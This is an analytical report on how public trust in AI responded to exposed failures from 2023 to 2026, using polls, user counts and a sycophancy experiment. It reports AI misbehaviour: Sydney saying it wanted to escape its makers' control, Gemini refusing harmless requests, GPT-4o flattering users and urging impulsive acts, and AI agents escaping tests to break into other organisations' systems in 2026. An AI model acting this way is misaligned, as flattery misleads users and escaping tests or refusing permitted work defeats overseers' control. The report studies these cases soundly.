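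The content of the conversations is also relevant to the argument about a successor system. The chatbot had written that it wanted to escape its makers' control, and it had tried to talk a user out of his marriage. Roose did not take this as proof of real desires, and suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction. Still, this behavior was closer to that of the system in premise 3 than a wrong answer is, and many testers responded by asking for longer conversations. But they had volunteered to try something new, and probably few came to depend on it in two weeks, so their reaction is weak evidence about people who use an assistant every day for work or advice.

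## Gemini's historical images and Google's AI search answers, 2024

In February 2024, a year after the Sydney episode, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of a Black George Washington and of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Many critics took the pictures as evidence of a political agenda inside Google, so the episode can help show whether damage to trust in a company's integrity lasts. In May, Google's search engine began to show AI-written answers, some of them absurd, which gave the public a second reason within three months to doubt Google.

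### How the pictures went wrong

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation on February 23 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He traced the pictures to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all of one ethnicity, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as pictures of a particular historical group. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive, which probably explains why it sometimes declined to draw white people.

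The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) describes how such tuning can be applied when a language model rewrites the user's short request as a detailed prompt for a separate system that draws the picture. One user got Gemini to print what looked like its instructions for the rewriting, which were to add gender and ethnicity to any request for a picture of people that left them out, and not to reveal the guidelines. Gemini may have made this text up, though it resembled instructions that had leaked from OpenAI's image generator.

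Google stopped Gemini from making images of people on February 22. Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", according to Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024). He was referring to text as well as images, as Gemini had also equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. He promised structural changes, a better launch process and more testing.

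Gemini's ability to generate images of people was unavailable for much longer than Bing's long conversations, which Microsoft had largely restored within six weeks. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would return over the following days, in English and for paying users. SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) dates that announcement to August 28. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users still could not make images of people in October. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that some free accounts gained the feature later. For at least six months, then, nobody could show whether they trusted the feature by using or avoiding it.

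### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% on February 26 and closed at $138.75, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response*. The newspaper put the loss in market value at about $70 billion. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) put it at $80 billion, which is closer to 4.5% of the company's value of about $1.8 trillion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* measured a 5.4% fall from the day of the pause. The S&P 500 lost only 0.3% over the same days, according to DP Tribune's *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, so the market as a whole can't explain the drop.

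Share prices are a poor measure of public trust, however, because they follow expected profits. Bloomberg News reported that investors were worried about Google falling behind in AI, which could worry them even if the public had not noticed the pictures. Prices also move this much for ordinary reasons. On October 28, 2026, Alphabet fell about 9% within an hour after its quarterly results disappointed analysts, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Even after that drop, the shares were at $295.20, more than twice their price after the Gemini sell-off.

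### Political intent or poor testing

Google's critics and defenders agreed that the company had deliberately tuned Gemini to show diverse people, but they disagreed about its motive and about whether the historical inaccuracies in the images resulted from that motive or from carelessness.

Critics attacked Google's honesty and principles, saying the pictures revealed what its staff believed. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, Musk blamed the product's lead, whose political posts were circulating online, for making Google's AI "so racist and sexist". The journalist Michael Shellenberger went further in Fox Business' *Is the Gemini fallout a 'Bud Light moment' for Google?*, accusing Google of manipulating both Gemini and its search engine to divide Americans and censor disfavoured views.

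Others saw a badly tested product. Semafor's reporter believed that nobody at Google had set out to depict Vikings as Black, and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told The Guardian that Google had rushed Gemini out to compete with OpenAI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also blamed poor testing, but he added that the company had not fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. Between them, Brin and Pichai, in his letter, had acknowledged bias but not intent, and critics could easily take this as a partial confession.

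These two interpretations lead to different predictions about recovery. If people had lost trust in Google's competence, accurate pictures should have restored it. If they had lost trust in its integrity, accurate pictures would matter little, because a company with a hidden agenda could simply have learned to hide it better. Shellenberger said as much when he argued that fixing Gemini would not be enough to regain the public's trust. (Experiments have compared how people respond to the two kinds of violation under controlled conditions.)

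### Republicans, Democrats and AI

If conservatives in particular had stopped trusting Google's integrity, a gap in trust between the parties should have opened in February 2024. The closest evidence is *AI & Politics ‘24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024), a survey of 1,020 US adults taken two months later, which asked about AI systems in general. It found that 36% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats thought AI answers on politics and policy were mostly biased against Republicans. Most people in each party were not sure.

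Part of that gap reflects a broader wariness of AI among Republicans, who were also more likely than Democrats to think the answers were biased against Democrats (23% to 14%). But general wariness can't explain all of it, because Republicans were 13 points more likely to see bias against their own party than against the other, while the difference among Democrats was one point. Republicans were also more likely to see a bias against white people, which was the charge against Gemini. However, there is no earlier wave of the survey to compare these results with, and many conservatives already suspected technology companies of liberal bias before the Gemini images appeared.

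By 2026, the partisan gap had reversed, and Republicans had become significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, according to Axios (2026), which publishes a yearly ranking of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows a similar pattern in Morning Consult's tracking of ten AI brands, including Gemini. In March and April 2026, average net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was 18.8 among Republicans and 10.9 among Democrats.

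This doesn't mean conservatives forgave Google. The figures cover several companies, and The Harris Poll attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI and to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power. The accusation against Gemini also persisted after the faulty images were gone. Fox News' *Google admits role in Biden censorship push* describes a later test in which Gemini named several Republican senators, but no Democrats, as having broken its hate-speech rules. Google replied that surveys rate Gemini among the least biased models. Still, the reversal shows that Republicans' distrust of AI companies could change, and that party politics may affect it more than fixing any product does.

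### The predicted boycott

Shellenberger called the affair Google's "Bud Light moment", after the boycott that followed the beer brand's partnership with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disagreed, telling Fox Business that Google's mistake was in its product, more like selling spoiled beer, while Bud Light's was in its marketing.

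If Shellenberger was right, Gemini should have lost users or at least struggled to gain them. The earliest user count here is from October 2024, eight months after the pictures. That figure and the one for March 2025 come from a slide in an antitrust case, reported in 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. Most of the later figures come from the Free Press Journal's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*.

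| Date | Monthly users of Gemini |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million |
| March 2025 | 350 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 750 million |
| July 2026 | over 950 million |
| October 2026 | 1 billion |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Gemini's audience grew elevenfold in two years, gaining 350 million users in the second year. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a boycott large enough to matter to Google, so the prediction failed. The scandal may still have had a smaller effect. Some people may have quit in February and March 2024, before these figures begin, and Gemini might have grown faster without the scandal. The whole market was also expanding. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

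Image generation, the kind of feature that had embarrassed Google in 2024, helped bring people to Gemini in 2025. Nano Banana, an image tool Google released that year, attracted more than 23 million new users, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini raggiunge 650 milioni di utenti* (2025). TecnoAndroid calls the tool's contribution decisive, which seems too strong, because Gemini gained 300 million users between March and October 2025.

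Net trust in Gemini also rose, by six points in the year to April 2026. This gain is especially relevant because Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", which is close to asking about integrity trust. In March and April 2026, 38% of American adults trusted Gemini a lot or some, and 15% trusted it not much or not at all. The other 47% had no opinion, whatever they had heard two years earlier, and people with no opinion of a product won't join a boycott of it.

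These surveys start too late to show whether trust fell in 2024. They also measure trust in Gemini, while Shellenberger's charge was against Google as a whole. Laughlin gives figures for both Gemini and Google in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind and Google itself is third. He thinks this gives Gemini an advantage there. Google's older reputation may also have protected Gemini in the United States, but the American figures don't test that.

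### Absurd answers in Search

In his February post, Raghavan stressed that Gemini was separate from Search and recommended Search for reliable information on current events. In May 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, short summaries written by a model, above the ordinary results in Search in the United States. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza and eating a small rock a day as part of a healthy diet.

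A second failure might do more damage than the first, because people can excuse one mistake as bad luck but may read two as a pattern. None of the available polls asked the same question before, between and after the two failures. CivicScience's *AI web search fields low consumer interest* reported that 48% of Americans surveyed after the launch were uninterested in AI-assisted search and 24% were interested. Fortune (2024) reported in September that 12% thought AI-assisted search results were always or often based on facts. Nearly one in three had trusted AI search in February 2023, but the lower figure may not mean that trust fell, because someone who thinks the results are only "sometimes" factual might still have told the earlier pollster that they trusted AI search.

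The two failures also differed in kind. The Overviews' recommendation to eat rocks gave people a reason to doubt Google's competence, but it had no obvious political motive, so it did not confirm the worst charge against the company's integrity. Even good polls would therefore have measured the effect of adding one kind of failure to another, which might be smaller than the effect of repeating the same kind.

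By February 2025 many British people had accepted AI search summaries, though without much enthusiasm. *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* (Pheby, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,001 adults, which asked about search engines in general rather than Google specifically. It found that 53% had seen the summaries often and 20% never had. Of those who had seen them, 42% found them trustworthy, 35% did not, and 52% found them useful, so at least a tenth found them useful without calling them trustworthy. Only 18% wanted to see more of them, while 38% wanted fewer.

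### Choosing Gemini and being shown an Overview

AI Overviews had more than a billion monthly users by the time Alphabet reported its third-quarter 2024 results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. This figure is almost useless as a measure of trust, because an Overview appears at the top of a results page without anyone asking for it, and a person who scrolls past it in irritation probably counts as a user. YouGov's 38% who wanted fewer summaries would be counted among the British users. A successor system placed in the same spot could reach a billion people on its first day, but it would influence only those who believed what they read there.

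Gemini's billion users are better evidence, since people have to open the app or website, but placement has helped there too. The Free Press Journal notes that Google has built Gemini into Search, its office software and its Android phones, whereas ChatGPT depends largely on its own app and site. More than 100 million of Gemini's users, about a tenth of the total, are on Apple's iOS. Most of them presumably sought Gemini out, since Google doesn't control what comes with the phone. Many Android users must have chosen it deliberately too, but Google's figures don't separate them from people who pressed a button that was already there.

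The court figures suggest that most early use of Gemini was light. It had nine million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025, a tenth of its monthly users both times. Its audience nearly quadrupled in those five months, but the typical user did not come back more often. Someone who opens an assistant once or twice a month probably does not rely on it for much.

Surveys offer a check on Google's own user counts. Pink's *Gemini Is No Longer Competing with ChatGPT for the Same Lane*, which draws on Morning Consult's research, puts active use of Gemini at 43%, with stronger growth among people aged 18 to 34. Respondents also increasingly associated Gemini with health information. This is a closer measure of trust than a monthly user count, because a wrong answer to a health question can harm the person who asked it. However, some respondents who say they use Gemini may be thinking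 of the summaries in Search.

Google's usage figures will soon make it harder to distinguish people who choose AI answers from people who come for the links and see the answers by default. In October 2026, Pichai said that Google was merging AI Overviews, traditional Search and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into one product, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. He also said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited the AI features.

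## ChatGPT's sycophantic update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. Many users seem to have liked this behavior, whereas almost anyone who saw Sydney's threats or Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers could tell that something had gone wrong. The episode complicates the idea that trust falls when a system misbehaves, because sycophancy can make people trust a system more while it serves them worse.

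The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this behaviour a safety concern, partly because people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

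### How the fault passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

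The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary reward signal gives a frank answer eight points and a flattering answer six. Training on that signal alone favours the frank answer. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer four points and the flattering one nine, and both signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 points to 12, and the model learns to flatter although nobody intended it to.

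OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it has not been shown to be the only cause.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

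The A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so this one measured much the same user approval that the new training signal had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would pass whether or not its advice was good. The only warning before the release came from testers whose job was to judge the model's behaviour.

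OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Who raised the alarm

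The A/B test had gone well, but *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users complained by flooding social media with examples of ChatGPT's over-eager tone. Goldman's own experience suggests how this tone could please people and then worry them. When she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

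A user rating a single answer can't easily tell whether a compliment is deserved. People who saw strangers' screenshots could tell that ChatGPT was praising everyone, and regular users could compare its tone with that of a week earlier. These comparisons make flattery easier to recognise, but a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't capture them. That may be why the public noticed a problem that users in the A/B test had not reported.

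Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that the behaviour went against the company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave that includes a section on avoiding sycophancy. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks the behaviour of AI models, warned that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

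Complaints drew a quick response from OpenAI, which began to act two days after the rollout finished. But people had mostly noticed the style of the answers, since two days is rarely long enough to follow bad advice and find out that it was bad. A model that agreed with its users just as often, but in a measured tone, might have drawn no complaints. Adler saw the same danger in the fix, saying that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious.

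No pollster seems to have asked the same question just before and just after the update, so how far trust in ChatGPT fell is unknown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Someone who finds a chatbot annoying may stop believing its compliments but still trust its answers on subjects such as tax law.

### Experiments on agreeable advice

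Experiments give a better idea of how people respond when a model quietly takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic 11 leading models were, then tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States in three experiments. The 2025 preprint covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added the third.

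To measure sycophancy, the team gave the models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared the replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's actions. Most of the models' replies took no clear side and were excluded. According to the preprint, the models endorsed the user in an average of 87% of the remaining replies, compared with 39% for human advisers. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

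One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the faulty update. It endorsed users in 91% of its clear replies to requests for advice. The update therefore seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency, and withdrawing the update would not by itself have ended it.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man revealed his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife miscarried. Participants read a reply that either approved of their imagined conduct or criticised it. The "tone" experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend. The "source" experiment, with 801 people, used only the machine-like replies but told some participants that a human had written them.

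In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

Afterwards, participants rated the model and their own conduct, on a scale of 0 to 7 for trust and 1 to 7 for everything else. Performance trust (whether the model is capable and dependable) corresponds roughly to competence trust, and moral trust (whether it is truthful and has integrity) corresponds to integrity trust. Willingness to repair the conflict combined three items, such as whether the participant should apologise. The table shows how many points higher or lower ratings were with an approving model than with a critical one. The tone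 experiment's figures are for machine-like replies.

| Rating | Tone experiment | Source experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

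The figures for the live conversation are the team's main preregistered results. After the team adjusted for participants' traits, including age, personality and attitude to AI, all four effects remained statistically significant: 0.30 for performance trust, 0.31 for moral trust, 0.51 for intention to return and −0.51 for willingness to repair. The gains in trust are modest on an eight-point scale, but they came from one short conversation.

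The design makes it hard to tell whether praise raised people's trust or criticism lowered it, because one model always approved, the other always disapproved, and there was no neutral model for comparison. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous types of conflict for the live conversations, and the critical model condemned users whatever they had done, so some participants may have been right to trust it less. The result is good evidence that people prefer a model that takes their side to one that takes the other side, but weaker evidence that they prefer flattery to fair criticism.

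The tone experiment gives some reason to think that fair criticism can compete with approval. When replies were machine-like, approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points. When replies had the tone of a close friend, the preprint's estimates imply that criticism earned about as much moral trust as approval. But these participants were judging an imagined dispute. In the live conversations, where participants discussed their own conflicts and both models were polite, the approving model kept its advantage.

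Participants do not seem to have noticed the bias. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of people in the approving condition and 8% in the critical one called the AI objective or unbiased in their written comments, a difference small enough to be chance. Few people raised the subject at all, so this is only a rough test. Users might miss sycophancy because models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to put their agreement in neutral, academic language (Stanford University, 2026). When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, a model credited them with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

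Agreement of this kind is much harder to detect than the gushing praise of April 2025, and if a successor system influenced people through it, they would have no failure to react to. A general distrust of AI might not protect them either. In the source experiment, people who thought an AI had written a reply gave it about one point less moral trust than people who thought a human had written it, but approval changed both groups' views of the dispute by about the same amount. A poll that finds low trust in AI therefore can't show that people resist its advice.

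Most of these results measure people's intentions immediately after a single exchange. The letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute are closer to a measure of behaviour. In them, 75% of people who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, suggested in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people may become more dependent on such validation over time, which one-session experiments can't test.

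The source experiment repeated the main findings with new participants, but the same team ran it with the same disputes, so an independent replication would provide stronger evidence. The experiments also did not test how people react when they learn that a model has been flattering them. Participants in the live conversations learned this only in a debriefing, after giving their ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy is visible, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise proves insincere. The public complaints about the April update fit that suggestion.

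### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and most users lost access to the older model. Some protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One student told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

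Users expressed similar feelings in other languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a model that felt "like a friend of my heart". But some complaints were practical. One English-speaking user found that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. In many of the posts that Lai studied, users also objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

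The protests bear on the second premise of the argument about a successor system, that it inherits the trust earlier assistants have built. GPT-5 had the same brand, interface and maker as GPT-4o, and OpenAI presented it as its most advanced model, but the protesters did not transfer their attachment to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which analyzed 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026, similarly found that users do not necessarily find a technical successor to be an effective replacement.

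In the preprint's tests, GPT-5 endorsed users in 91% of its clear replies to requests for advice, the same rate as the older version of GPT-4o. Yet *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". They may have missed GPT-4o's manner of speaking, or a working routine built around its habits, rather than its agreement.

It is unclear how many users felt this way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, while hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Most users presumably opened the app, found GPT-5 and carried on, which is the kind of inheritance the premise describes. Attachment is also different from trust, since a person can miss GPT-4o's company and still follow GPT-5's advice about a medicine.

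The protesters evidently stayed loyal to GPT-4o, although OpenAI had apologised for the model's sycophancy only a few months earlier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regarded this loyalty as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement even if it has no wish to survive. Some people at OpenAI had little sympathy for the protests. According to Wu, a staff member who posts as "roon" wrote in November that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

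After the reversal, OpenAI gradually reduced GPT-4o's role. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice, six months after protests had led the company to keep it.

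### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The complaints of April 2025 were mostly about an irritating tone, but much more serious accusations came later. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues cite a news report on the lawsuit when discussing cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions that the plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT.

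These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in a death. Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update, so the update can't have contributed. If sycophancy was a factor, it was the everyday kind that GPT-4o had already shown in November 2024. The update's gushing praise became a public scandal in about two days, while the lawsuit over Raine's death came more than four months after he died. Outsiders see little of private conversations, and the person in the conversation may not see agreement as a fault.

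### ChatGPT's users in 2025

ChatGPT kept growing throughout this period. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in early August and 800 million in early October. ChatGPT gained an average of nearly 50 million users a month between March and August, and grew at about the same pace in the two months after the GPT-4o protests began.

These counts were taken too far apart to reveal a brief fall in use after the April update. They also don't show how much each person used ChatGPT, or for what. Someone who had stopped asking it for personal advice but still used it to correct their spelling would count as a weekly user. The growth does rule out a large and lasting loss of users.

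The numbers are better evidence about reliance than Bing's flat market share was after Sydney, because many of ChatGPT's users already depended on it for daily help, as OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the update. But some users may have stayed with ChatGPT because it agreed with them. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the approving model raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 13% compared with the critical one. ChatGPT's growth therefore doesn't prove that people had recognised the fault and decided to overlook it.

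## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the national polls

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents from several laboratories had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the open-source AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and that OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations on July 30. Pointer (2026) notes in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that the targets also included research institutions and several government agencies.

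These failures came closer to premise 3 of the argument about a successor system than any earlier episode. Sydney had only written that it wanted to escape its makers' control, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company's systems before either company knew. This made them a strong candidate for an exposed failure that would make the public lose trust in AI. Pollsters also surveyed Americans about AI many times in 2026, so there is more evidence than there was for Sydney or the sycophantic update. But most of the decline in opinion they recorded happened before July.

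### Opinion before the break-ins

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March 2026, found that trust in what AI tells people was about the same as in April 2025. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their daily lives and from 54% to 64% for education.

As after the Tempe crash, much of the change came from people without an opinion. The share who gave no opinion about AI's effect on daily life fell by seven points, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by four.

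These results are compatible because the trust question is about competence, meaning whether the information is right. A parent can find a chatbot as accurate as it was last year and still worry more about its effect on homework. Quinnipiac University came closer to measuring trust in integrity when it asked whether the people leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 5% said they did, 47% said they did not, and 46% did not know enough to say. There are no earlier results for this question.

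The longest-running poll series on trust itself comes from the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, which have asked Americans every year since 2023 whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* covers the 2023 survey. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) cover the next three.

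| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Say AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Say AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Gallup reports that attitudes toward AI improved in the two years before 2026. The Gemini and ChatGPT failures both happened in that period, so Gallup's polls are a rough test of whether those failures damaged trust in AI as a whole.

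Gallup's 2024 survey began on April 29, less than ten weeks after Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen nine points over the year. The absurd search answers spread shortly after that survey closed. The next survey ran from May 5 to 12, 2025, and began within a week of OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic update. Trust in businesses' use of AI had risen eight points, to the highest level in the series.

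Neither scandal was large enough to reverse the national trend. The 2025 result is stronger evidence of this, because a week is too short for most people to have got over a serious shock. But the question is too broad to measure the effect well. Someone asked about "businesses" may think of a bank or an employer, so Gallup could have recorded rising trust in businesses even if trust in ChatGPT had dropped for a while.

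The improvement also left out young adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who thought AI did more harm than good had already risen from 27% to 36% between 2024 and 2025, while the national figure stayed at 31%. More favourable answers from older people must have offset the rise. In 2026 that share rose another 11 points among young adults, and the share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%. The turn against AI that looks sudden in the national average had started at least a year earlier in this age group.

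The latest survey ran from May 4 to 11, more than two months before Hugging Face's disclosure (Gallup, 2026). The break-ins therefore can't explain the fall in trust from 31% to 27%. Part of that fall may have little to do with AI. In the same survey, the share of Americans who saw businesses as a positive force in people's lives also fell four points, from 65% to 61%.

While doubts about AI's effects grew, opinions of its ability improved slightly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI performed worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds thought AI did about as well as a person. Gallup asked these questions only in 2023 and 2026, so the figures don't show whether trust in AI's competence kept rising through the final year.

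The last detailed survey before OpenAI's finding has the strongest design. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing each person's two answers gives the same result.

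Other pollsters also found that the decline began before July, or found no decline. Trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 in Morning Consult's polling, and concern about AI barely changed in Pew's surveys up to June 2026.

### Polls taken after July

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. Theirs is the only repeated question covered here with published figures from after the break-ins. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative effect, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The 35% in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* probably comes from the same question in the spring.

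If so, the negative share rose by four points between spring and September. With samples of this size, the real change could be anything from zero to about eight points. A trend that began before the break-ins could also explain the rise. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had grown by about a point a month over the previous year, and five more months at that rate would add five points. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, and the Annenberg panel found no such trend between winter and summer.

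A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, taken from September 24 to 28, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The 64% figure was the most widely reported result of the autumn, and readers could easily assume it was a reaction to the break-ins.

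Similar polls from before July make that unlikely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a running summary of the firm's research, gives 66% in March, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Differences in wording affect the results (Pew recorded 16% as not sure), so the lower figure in September doesn't mean that people had relaxed. But even after the summer's break-ins, the share was still within the range found between February and May. The answers may also reflect a more general unease, since 80% of Americans told Ipsos in 2025 that the world was changing too fast.

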